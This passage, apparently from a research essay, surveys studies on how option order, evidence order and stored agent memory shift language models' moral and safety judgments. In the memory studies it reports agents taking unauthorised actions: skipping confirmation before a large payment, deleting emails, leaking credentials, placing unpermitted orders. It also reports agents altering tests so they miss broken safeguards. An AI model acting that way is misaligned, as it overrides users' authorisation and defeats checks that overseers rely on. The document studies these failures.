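Researchers can average a model's answers over two orders even if the model has no position. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of exactly zero on every dilemma, which looks the same as indifference. Agreement between several methods that do not share biases would be better evidence of an underlying position.

Huang compared the balanced yes/no stance with two other measures, one of which was a set of ratings of how acceptable each action was. The rating questions took several forms. They used three wordings, asked about both the action and its alternative, and had a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 whose high end sometimes meant acceptable and sometimes unacceptable. A typical model's ratings differed much more between dilemmas than between these forms. On a stance scale from −1 to 1, its ratings of the same dilemma varied by 0.10 to 0.21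 between forms, while its ratings of different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points.

Repeating the same question would have revealed little of this variation. In the median configuration, the form of the question accounted for about 90% of the variance between forms, and differences between repeated runs accounted for about 10%.

For the other measure, the models read a dilemma and stated in their own words what they would do. Two other language models then separately classified each decision. Of the responses, 97.5% took a clear side, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of those they had both scored. In the median configuration, the decisions correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes/no stance, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

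This is strong evidence that the answers reflect something more stable than a preference for a word or a line. Differences between models also remained after balancing. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action in a dilemma set in Rwanda as almost fully acceptable (+0.99), while the average for other leading models was −0.67. Its written decisions agreed with its ratings. The disagreement therefore seems to be a real difference in moral judgment.

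The agreement has limits, however. A correlation measures whether a model's answers follow a similar pattern across the dilemmas under two methods, so it would not change if one method made every action look slightly more acceptable. The models may also have seen these dilemmas during training, which could make their answers more consistent than on unfamiliar cases. In an earlier phase of the research, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with reasoning off, varied by 0.40 between forms of the rating question, about twice as much as the least consistent of the leading models. The third view may therefore describe large, recent models better than the small ones in Oh and Demberg's experiments.

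### Reordered options are not reordered arguments

Huang's results cover option order but not evidence order. Every trial left the text of the dilemma unchanged and varied only the question that followed it, so the model always read the facts and considerations in the same order.

Suppose the agent first reads the memo in favour of publishing landlords' names and then the opposing memo. Its stance might be +0.3 after an experimenter balances the wording and order of the answers. With the memos reversed, the balanced stance might be −0.1. Even if the agent's answers had no bias towards "yes", "no" or any answer position within each condition, its judgment would still depend on the order of the memos.

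The guilt ratings described earlier show that something like this happens. GPT-4o's ratings changed with the order of the evidence, and a preference for a particular word, letter or line cannot explain the change, because the model gave a number instead of choosing from printed options. A general preference for high or low numbers would have affected both orders equally. These were factual judgments, however, so they do not show a change in values.

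A defender of the third view could reply, perhaps correctly, that the model applied the same values to evidence it had understood differently. An agent that reads about threats to landlords before tenants' rights might conclude that threats are more common, and recommend privacy without caring any less about tenants. Asking the model separate factual questions, as in the earlier workshop example, could test this explanation, but balancing the answer options could not.

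Tests that change the content of a dilemma can test more than option swaps do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made surface edits to 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit, changed the narrator's point of view, and added cues meant to persuade. These changes test whether a judgment depends on how the story is told, but they do not isolate the effect of the order in which arguments appear.

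### Biased answers still have effects

A model's tendency to answer "no" can change an agent's decision even when the model's values stay the same. Suppose a city's software prompts an agent with "Do you approve of publishing these names?" A model that nearly always answers "no" keeps the names private. If the prompt is instead "Do you oppose publishing these names?", the same model answers "no" again and the names go online. For a researcher measuring the model's values, this tendency is an error to remove, but people affected by the decision may care only about the answer.

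An experimenter can ask the question in both orders and average the answers, but an agent usually asks or answers once and then acts. Order is most likely to change close decisions, which are often the ones people want advice on. Letting the agent state its decision in its own words avoids a list of options, but software or another model then has to interpret the response correctly.

A correction based on past tests may also go out of date. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model name stayed the same. Huang could not identify the cause. The model's bias in the usual yes/no order stayed at −0.27, so a developer who measured only that bias would have missed the change.

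An agent's answer can also affect its later work. If the agent saves "publication rejected" to its notes, the next session may load that decision without the question that produced it. The agent then has a stored reason to keep the names private, even though the bias began in the answer format.

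## The view that accumulated content matters more than its order

An agent that has worked for a city housing office for a year may hold hundreds of notes about unsafe flats, angry landlords and earlier decisions. According to the fourth view, the content of those notes affects its advice on whether to publish landlords' names more than their order does. If so, anyone worried about the agent's judgment should first check what it has stored. There is strong evidence that stored content can change what agents do, but much less on how its influence compares with that of order.

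### How memory systems select the past

A long-running agent usually stores more than its context can hold, so software has to select what the model reads. The simplest method is a buffer that holds a fixed number of recent items and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. Another method searches by meaning. It converts each stored item and the new request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the items closest to the request, regardless of their age.

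Other systems store summaries. MemoryBank replaces the original events with summaries of blocks of time, and MemTree arranges items in a tree whose upper entries summarise the ones below. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can make a stored preference stronger or weaker. Many current agents also write their own notes in ordinary text files, so they do much of the selection when they decide what to write down.

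The classic formula for choosing memories comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village of 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The original formula gives each term an adjustable weight, but the released program set all three weights to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that retrieve stored items still use this scheme.

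Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives a memory when it stores it. Cleaning a room scored 2 and asking someone on a date scored 8. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time:

recency = 0.995^hours

This gives about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The decay starts when the program last retrieved the memory, not when the event happened, so a note that the agent consults every day stays at about 0.89 or above.

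Before adding the three parts, the program rescales each one so that the highest value among the memories becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Suppose the housing agent has only three notes, with importance ratings of 2, 6 and 9 and similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The rescaled values are:

| Note | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection spreadsheet uploaded | 1 hour ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
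| Threats against a landlord | 1 day ago | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.18 |
| Tenant's injury on faulty stairs | 1 week ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If there is room for only one note, the agent reads the one about the threats. If it had looked up the note about the injury an hour ago, that note would score 3.00 and the one about the threats 1.37. The order in which an agent consults its notes can therefore determine which side of the question it reads next.

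### Testing a memory as it grows

Counting an agent's errors over time does not isolate the effect of its memory, because its tasks change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (May 2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, written as the company approached collapse. Safety violations accumulated, but they also did so for an assistant with no memory. Over that period, the volume of email surged and its topics became more sensitive.

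To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers built a memory from the first part of a stream of messages, froze it, and gave the agent 40 fixed requests without letting it store them. They repeated this every 200 messages. They also ran each request on the same model with no memory. They counted a response as a memory-induced violation only if a language model judged it unsafe and the no-memory response safe, and the unsafe content matched something retrieved from memory.

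The streams came from Enron mailboxes and from two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. There was no attacker. In one example, an employee asked what severance pay to expect. The memory had merged two colleagues' payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent promised £20,000. Other responses passed one person's details to another, or relied on facts that a later message had corrected.

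The researchers tested eight memory designs. In the synthetic offices, designs that searched widely through the past reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% as their history grew, while the recent-only buffer stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates were lower for the Enron mailboxes, but the designs ranked in the same order. A wide search is more likely to return a record from the wrong context. The buffer has usually dropped such records, along with older information that might be useful.

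To separate the effect of the amount of history from the effect of its order, the researchers kept the number of messages and the 40 requests fixed and changed the order in which the messages entered memory. They shuffled blocks of 50 messages in one version, keeping the order within each block, and shuffled every message individually in the other. Violations still rose with stored history after the block shuffle. After the complete shuffle, violations still rose in several designs, and the buffer stayed comparatively safe.

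MemTree was the main exception. Its violation rate fell substantially after the complete shuffle, so the natural order had been making it less safe. The researchers attribute this to its tree structure, which is more sensitive to the order of neighbouring messages. They conclude that accumulated content is the main cause of the rise and that order has a secondary effect, which depends on the system's design.

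The violation rates are probably too high. A person checked 855 pairs of responses and found that the judge had caught all 81 memory-induced violations but had also flagged 80 pairs that were not violations. According to the researchers, the causes of these false alarms did not depend on the length of the history, so they would raise every point on the curve without creating an upward trend. The researchers had also chosen the main set of requests because at least one design had failed on them in a pilot. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

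In a separate test, the researchers used agents that work directly with a user's files and programs. Each agent had a note in its memory describing a routine that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversations to that memory. None of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a credential without the added text, but with 20,000 tokens, they exposed credentials in 10% to 35% of the 20 tasks. The researchers suggest that the added text diluted the agents' attention to safety instructions. The test provides little evidence about order because they did not shuffle the text, and adding it can change how far the note is from the request.

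All these outcomes are unsafe conduct, such as leaking data or making unauthorised promises. They are not opinions about right and wrong.

### What a steady average can hide

The shuffling results are averages over the 40 requests. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in an average of D across questions, so the violation rate could stay steady even if the responses changed.

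Xu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in *RoutePrism*, their study of factual recall. One memory they tested kept only the last three records to arrive. Reversing the records' order changed accuracy by 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet answers from the two orders disagreed 49 percentage points more often than repeated answers from the same order. The memory had kept mostly different records under each order, and gains on some questions offset losses on others.

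In this case, order mattered because it determined the content. The same was true of the memory program in the earlier budgeting example, which keeps one record from each group. Reversing the order changed 56% of answers when order could affect only which record the program kept, and 10% when it could affect only the grouping.

A memory that never deletes anything and searches only by meaning finds much the same records whatever order they arrived in, so shuffling them has little effect. At least one of the eight designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested works this way. For that design, the result partly follows from how the memory is built, so it is weaker evidence about how models weigh what they read.

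Order tends to matter more when an agent keeps revising a single set of lessons, because each revision starts from the previous one. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled a series of training tasks, froze the resulting memories and tested them on the same programming problems. The scores varied noticeably with the order, but less so when a controller could reject some updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, a method that consolidated its memory was less sensitive to task order than two methods that kept editing their skills, but its average gain was smaller.

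The effect of order can also be modest. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark was 38.0% when similar tasks appeared together and 42.4% when the researchers shuffled them. On all six benchmarks, the best setting with memory beat the one without it in every order tested. These results support this view, but they concern an agent's competence rather than its values.

### Changed answers after debate and reading

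Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model moral and political questions before and after a task that added text to its context. In one task, two models debated for ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether to move a ventilator to a patient more likely to survive, and 30 requests that raised safety concerns.

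After the debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers across moral and safety questions combined. When the researchers asked models to choose actions instead of stating a view, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its choices. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated answers but 40.0% of its actions, so changes in a model's stated answers may not reliably indicate how much its actions have changed.

In another task, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, the most of the six models tested. The answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research instead, they changed fewer answers, ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

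More text did not always produce more change. With conservative texts, the shift generally kept growing as the models read more, but with progressive texts it usually came early or not at all. When one model tried to persuade another, stated answers changed in the first few rounds, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

The researchers also tested whether a few relevant sentences caused the changes in answers. On a smaller set of political questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. It still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts matters more than specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed 90% when it read only those 200 sentences. The texts may have repeated their message so often that either the 200 sentences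 or the remaining text was enough to change the answers.

A before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of order, because it compares one sequence of material with no material at all. Let J(0) be the agent's rating of publication before it reads anything. Using the earlier notation, the change after it reads memo A and then memo B has two parts:

J(AB) − J(0) = content effect + D/2

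The content effect is the average rating over both orders minus the starting rating, and D is the difference between the two orders. Suppose the agent starts at 7 and gives 4 after reading A and then B, a change of −3. The explanation depends on the rating it would have given after the reverse order:

| Rating after B then A | Content effect | Order effect (D/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |
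| 10 | 0 | −3 |

A researcher who tests only one order can't tell the three cases apart. Debates are even harder to test in more than one order, because reversing the rounds would put replies before the arguments they answer. The 54.7% figure therefore shows that a long exchange can change a model's answers to moral and safety questions, but some of that change may come from who spoke last.

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) varied the moral content of a context while keeping its form constant. A model plays a character, such as Alex, who receives €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. In one version of the test, the model first reads about three unrelated things the character has done, of which zero to three are good deeds and the rest are neutral. In most of the eight small open models tested, the good choice generally became more likely as the number of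 good deeds rose. Bad deeds usually had little effect.

Each version contained three past deeds, so the length of the history does not explain the trend. This is some of the clearest evidence that accumulated moral content can change a moral choice. However, the model was playing a character and may have been continuing the character's story instead of expressing its own values. The experiment also compared different deeds and did not test the same deeds in different orders.

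### Harmless sessions, harmful notes

A single ordinary request can change an agent's later behavior. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents low-risk chores, such as deleting old test results. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions, which the researchers then loaded into a new session with a much more serious task.

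One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never applied the configuration in ten runs. With a memory note that the user did not want to confirm actions, it applied it in all ten. Across 300 serious scenarios in four groups, such notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to between 66% and 81%, depending on the group. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose to between 35% and 58%.

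The researchers distinguish two ways an agent can overgeneralise. When writing a note, it may turn permission for one deletion into a standing rule against asking for confirmation, and it can later do harm by following that note exactly. When reading, it may apply a memory to situations the memory does not cover. To detect this second problem, the researchers replaced the note with a transcript of the original session. A transcript does not broaden what the user said, so any unsafe action it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

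Both problems occurred. These are the rates of unsafe action in 100 everyday scenarios where the agent should have checked with the user:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

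A language model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction. But even the notes it rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Better wording alone would probably not prevent the unsafe actions.

Notes also changed how the models evaluated people's work. Some users blamed a setback, such as a failed exam, on feedback that hadn't pointed out their errors, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. With notes from these sessions, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. With notes from users who had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 became more lenient, choosing the user's weaker poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. These are judgments of quality rather than morality, but they show that memory can change a model's standards as well as its habits.

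The effect did not always increase with the number of sessions. In another experiment, agents repeatedly fixed outdated software tests for code that worked correctly. They then faced the reverse situation, in which the test was right and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The table shows how often the agents changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault:

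| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 54% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 11% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 7% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

Both Sonnet models hid more than half of the faults after one session. Opus 4.8 hid fewer after 15 sessions than after ten, but this may be chance because each figure comes from only six notes. A note's content can therefore matter more than the amount of experience behind it.

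Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to be ones for which the memories were inappropriate, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Most of the models were also versions of Claude. The experiments compared having a memory with having none, so they show that content can have a large effect but do not measure the effect of order.

### Stored preferences and tool settings

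Memory can also affect how an agent carries out a task, even when the task itself is right. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users' personal preferences change the settings agents choose for professional tools. In one scenario, a user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose quick rather than thorough checks before merging a large product catalogue. Similarly, a housing agent that rightly decided to publish landlords' names might allow too little time for appeals because its user dislikes waiting.

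The researchers tested eight models in 105 scenarios. With irrelevant preferences in memory, the models changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with between 5% and 12% with neutral personal memories. A small share of biased memories could produce almost the full effect, which again suggests that the amount of stored material is not the main factor.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories also shared words, such as "quick", with the tool settings. When the researchers paired the memories with different scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

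Memory software can make the problem worse by removing the context of a preference. It may store a remark about holiday spending as a general instruction to choose the cheapest option, with no sign that the remark concerned holidays. None of these memories came from an attacker, although an attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting memories.

### Would shuffling memory change a moral verdict?

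Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled memories but measured unsafe conduct rather than ethical verdicts. Geng and colleagues asked moral questions, and La Cava and Tagarelli tested moral choices, but both studies varied the content rather than its order. These studies therefore leave open whether shuffling an agent's memory would change its ethical verdicts.

Ethical verdicts may be more sensitive to order than data leaks are, because a leak requires only one record to be present. If a search returns another patient's diagnosis, its position among the results may hardly matter. A verdict on publishing landlords' names depends on how the agent weighs several considerations, and the guilt ratings described earlier show that order can affect how a model combines conflicting evidence. A long history would not necessarily prevent this, since in the belief-adjustment model a strong final item still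 moves the judgment, however many items came before it.

Order can also affect what accumulates. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents often produce a very similar output when a new task closely resembles a stored one, and that errors in stored records can spread to later work. Suppose the housing agent's first case involves threats against a landlord, and it decides against publication and saves that decision. When a case about dangerous flats arrives, it retrieves the decision and follows it. If the dangerous flats had come first, the agent might have saved a decision in favour of publication and followed it in the case about threats.

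To detect this effect, the experimenter would have to clear the agent's memory and present the original cases again in a different order. Shuffling the saved decisions afterwards would not reveal it, because the agent would already have made them.

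## Whether later information ought to count more

An agent that changes its verdict when information is reordered is making a mistake only if the order carried no relevant information. If a clerk uploads two memos in the order they came off the printer, that order should not affect the agent's advice. But if the second memo withdraws the first, the agent would be wrong to give them equal weight.

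### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to revise a probability, and it gives order no role when the evidence is fixed. Take the factual claim that publishing landlords' names gets flats repaired sooner. An agent starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and reads repair records from two cities. The likelihood ratio of each set is how many times more probable those records would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One city's records have a ratio of 3, which favours the claim, and the other's have a ratio of 1/2, which counts against it. The rule multiplies:

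final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio = 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. In the reverse order the calculation is 1 × 1/2 × 3, which is also 1.5. The agent's belief after the first piece of evidence is 0.75 in one order and 0.33 in the other, but it ends at 0.6 either way.

This holds only if each ratio is the right one given what the agent has already read. Suppose a study has a ratio of 3, and a newspaper article that merely summarises it would have a ratio of 2 for someone who had not seen the study. The correct ratios then depend on the order:

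| Reading order | First ratio | Second ratio | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, then article | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Article, then study | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

A document can deserve more weight when it comes first, because later it may only repeat what the agent has already read. But the documents' combined weight should be the same whatever order they come in. An agent that multiplied the ratios 3 and 2 would reach odds of 6 and count the study twice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which has a language model estimate the ratios, warns of this over-counting. For the update to be exact, each estimate would have to take into account the full history or an adequate summary of it.

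Under Bayes' rule, the order in which an agent receives the same evidence does not change its final belief. A similar principle seems right for values, even though Bayes' rule does not settle how much tenants' safety matters compared with a landlord's reputation. Two agents who know the same facts and care about the same things have no reason to disagree just because they read those facts in a different order.

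Language models do not meet this standard exactly. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that they cannot be exact Bayesian predictors, because their predictions change with the order of the data even when that order carries no information. It also shows that averaging predictions over several orders does at least as well, on average, as using the prediction from a single order.

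A model can forecast accurately and still be inconsistent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* describes three versions of a model trained to judge biological hypotheses. The version with the most accurate forecasts also had the largest primacy bias, enough to move a belief of 50% to about 56%. Nearly all the models tested in the paper also revised their beliefs too much after each new result, by a factor of about eight in the worst case. This fault is separate from favouring later results, because a model can exaggerate early and late evidence alike.

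### Averaging opinions one at a time

Some ways of combining opinions favour the last one even if the judge has no bias towards recent text. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, gives the example of Anna, who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her local cinema is showing a certain film. Whenever she meets an equally reliable friend, she moves halfway to the friend's view. If the first friend's probability is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. If she meets them in the reverse order, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. Her final view gives the last friend a weight of one half and the first friend a weight of one quarter.

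An agent that stores a rating of a policy and averages in each new memo would have the same problem. It could avoid it by averaging all the opinions at once, which gives Anna 0.5 in either order, or by counting how many opinions its stored rating already contains and weighting the rating accordingly. Gardiner points out that the count would have to cover the people consulted too, since their views may already include other people's. If a summary kept the rating but dropped the count, the recency effect would return.

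Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, prefer to merge probabilities by multiplying the odds. In their example, a reader thinks a claim is 40% likely and then reads a newspaper columnist who puts it at 80%. Multiplying the odds gives about 73%, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%. Under some neutral assumptions, multiplication is the only method that guarantees the same final opinion regardless of the order in which someone reads several columnists. It suits opinions that rest on separate evidence, because if the columnists had all based their opinions on the same study, multiplication would count that study several times.

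An agent that follows Bayes' rule can update using only its latest probability and the new evidence. For this to work, the latest probability must summarise everything relevant in the earlier evidence, a requirement that Sarnoff (2025) calls prior sufficiency in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*. If pieces of evidence overlap, the agent also has to remember what it has already counted.

### When the sequence is part of the evidence

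Later information should count more when it changes what is true now. If in March a council committee permits the housing office to publish names, and in May it withdraws that permission, the office may not publish them in June, however well argued the March decision was. Preferences work similarly. A user who asks for short reports and later asks for full detail now wants full detail, not a report of medium length.

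A correction changes how much weight an earlier statement should get. If an inspector reports that 14 flats failed and then explains that 14 was a typing error for 4, the right estimate is 4, not a number between 4 and 14.

A rebuttal can remove the basis for an argument. Suppose one memo objects that owners cannot appeal before publication, and another shows that the rules give them 30 days to do so. The second memo should prevail wherever it appears, because it removes the first one's main premise. Coming last, as the closing side in a debate does, would not by itself justify giving it more weight.

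The order of information is sometimes evidence because a person chose it. A witness who mentions a threat only at the end of a long statement may be embarrassed about it or saving it for effect. Neither inference would make sense if a computer had shuffled the sentences.

It is not always clear whether evidence stays the same when its order is reversed. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, ask whether a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl has seen two events or a single event in which a laugh turns into a scowl. If she has seen a single event, a scowl followed by a laugh is different evidence.

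The philosopher Marc Lange used a related point to defend a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, in which the order of updates can affect the result. He argued that reversing the updates does not reverse the experiences behind them (Cassell 2019, *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*). For instance, a clerk's first glance at a faded signature might leave her 70% sure that it is genuine, and a second glance 40% sure. If the two glances had come in the opposite order, they would probably have produced different numbers, because the second figure reflects what she had already seen.

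For permissions, preferences and corrections, as with the charity's rules on anonymous donations, the order of events matters, not the order in which the agent reads about them.

### Learning from an earlier case

Case order is harder to assess, because one dilemma does not correct or cancel another. Some philosophers treat the order effects in trolley cases as evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable. Horne and Livengood reply that this argument confuses two kinds of effect. In an updating effect, people judge each case as they read it, so those who read the switch case second have already thought about pushing a man to his death. In what they call a genuine ordering effect, people judge only after reading all the cases, and the order still affects their judgments.

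Researchers have documented many updating effects, but Horne and Livengood argue that such an effect is not by itself a reason to distrust a judgment, because people may have learned something relevant from the earlier case. They discuss an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a moral belief, and Horne and others then changed that agreement with a single dilemma about a transplant. Genuine ordering effects would be more troubling, but Horne and Livengood consider the evidence for them weak. They add that a rule against trusting any judgment that shows an ordering effect would also require distrusting memory, perception and testimony.

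The natural reply is that people's verdict on a case should not depend on which case they saw first. If considering the push case gives people a reason to judge the switch case differently, those who see the push case second should revise their answer to the switch case. They should then agree with the people who saw the push case first.

The evidence suggests that people who have read the same cases in different orders do not always agree. Lombrozo's participants read both trolley cases before rating them, and order still affected their ratings. Among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, 62% of those who had read a switch-type case before a push-type one later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read them in the reverse order. Professional philosophers are unlikely to have learned enough from a few short dilemmas to justify that gap.

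Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that two decades of data point towards stability, which suggests that order effects may be uncommon. Occasional order effects don't discredit moral judgment as a whole, just as optical illusions don't discredit eyesight.

An experimenter can separate the effect of learning from the effect of order more easily with a language model than with people. The model can judge the switch case alone, then after the push case, and then in fresh sessions after reading both cases, in a different order each time. If the verdicts from the fresh sessions agree, a difference between the first two verdicts may have come from learning. If they differ, learning from the cases cannot be the whole explanation.

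### Whether reflection may depend on its path

Even an ideal reasoner might reach different moral conclusions by different routes. According to the uniqueness thesis, which Gardiner describes as controversial, a body of evidence supports at most one degree of confidence in a claim. Someone who rejects the thesis can accept that two careful people can reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same memos about landlords. Gardiner still regards it as a bold step to say that order alone can reasonably determine which conclusion someone reaches, though she allows for special cases in which early evidence changes how someone should interpret later evidence.

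The order in which people receive information can also change which reasons they end up with. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* begins with two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. If both read the same mixed set of studies, and each looks harder for flaws in the studies they dislike, they will notice different flaws and end up with different reasons. Each person's conclusion may fit what they noticed, but the uneven search is still a fault. An agent that scrutinises only the second of two memos has the same fault.

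Past decisions can also create obligations. Once the office has published one landlord's name, it has a reason, in fairness, to treat the next similar landlord the same way. That reason comes from what the office did to a real person, so it would not exist if the agent had only thought about the two cases in that order.

An agent can check whether order should matter by asking if it could cite the order as a reason for its verdict. It could reasonably change a recommendation because the tenants withdrew their complaint on Tuesday, but not because their memo was the second attachment. If two orderings lead to opposite verdicts and the agent can't give a reason like the withdrawal, the question is probably close, and reporting one confident verdict misleads the user.

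### Outdated preferences

Agents also make the opposite mistake and give new information too little weight. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a user's current preference after the user has replaced or reversed an old one. With the whole conversation in context, the small model Qwen3-8B relied on the outdated preference in 56% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 16%. Replacing the full conversation with any of seven memory systems raised DeepSeek's rate to between 22% and 49%.

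Failure to find the new preference explains only part of this. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference for Qwen3-8B in 98.57% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. With another system, Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it saw only the updated preference and 26% when it saw both. This suggests that seeing the old preference lowered accuracy, but does not prove it, because the cases in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on this task in every setting tested.

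Xiang and colleagues did not swap the order of the preferences, so their results are not primacy effects in the strict sense, and they concern what a user wants rather than what is right. But they do show a risk in the simplest way to correct recency effects, which is to train a model to give early and late statements equal weight. That training could make the model worse at noticing that someone has changed their mind.

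### Permissions nobody gave

An agent that misjudges which instruction still applies may act without permission. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent's owner told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when software compacted its context, and it deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review. The earlier instruction should still have applied in full.

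The benchmark EAL-Bench uses one model to write a memory from an organisation's records and another to act on that memory without seeing the records. A hidden ledger determines which actions the organisation has authorised. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000. An amendment narrows this to lunches. A purchasing database, which cannot grant permission, later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model then records refreshments as permitted, and the second places a $6,000 order for them.

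The table shows how often agents carried out unauthorised requests when the memory consisted of structured records:

| Area | Memory written from the full history | Memory updated step by step | Memory rebuilt every three steps | Writer told to record only approvers' grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 1.5% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.6% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 20.4% |
| Finance | 0.3% | 45.9% | 0.7% | 11.8% |

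When the memory was updated step by step, it wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, with the highest rate in finance. The acting model went ahead with these requests in 99.0% of trials, but in 1 of 390 after the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one.

These errors came from giving later text either too much weight or too little. In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a later remark for a new grant of permission. Cerruti and colleagues isolated this effect by generating procurement histories that differed only in how often someone restated an old, superseded permission. The memory showed false permission for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four. In cybersecurity, the most common error was that a genuine change never reached the memory because the writer's update was malformed or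 otherwise failed a check, so the old permission stayed in force.

The two errors need different remedies. Telling writers to record only what an authorised approver had granted helped where they believed later remarks too readily, but in cybersecurity it roughly doubled the rate of unauthorised actions because writers produced more malformed updates. Rebuilding the memory from the full history helped in all three areas, though how much it helped depended on when it was done. In a smaller procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading restatements, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

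An agent's own records can mislead it too. When the researchers fed the acting model's log back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Keeping the full history does not always prevent unauthorised actions either. A model that read the raw cybersecurity records, with no memory in between, still carried out 43 of 128 unauthorised requests.

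An agent therefore cannot decide by date alone which of two stored statements should prevail. Ding and colleagues suggest recording, for each stored item, what authorises it and whether later items may revise or replace it. Under this scheme, a committee's withdrawal would cancel its earlier permission, but a database entry would not. An instruction to confirm before acting would stay in force until its owner lifted it.

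### Testing for both mistakes

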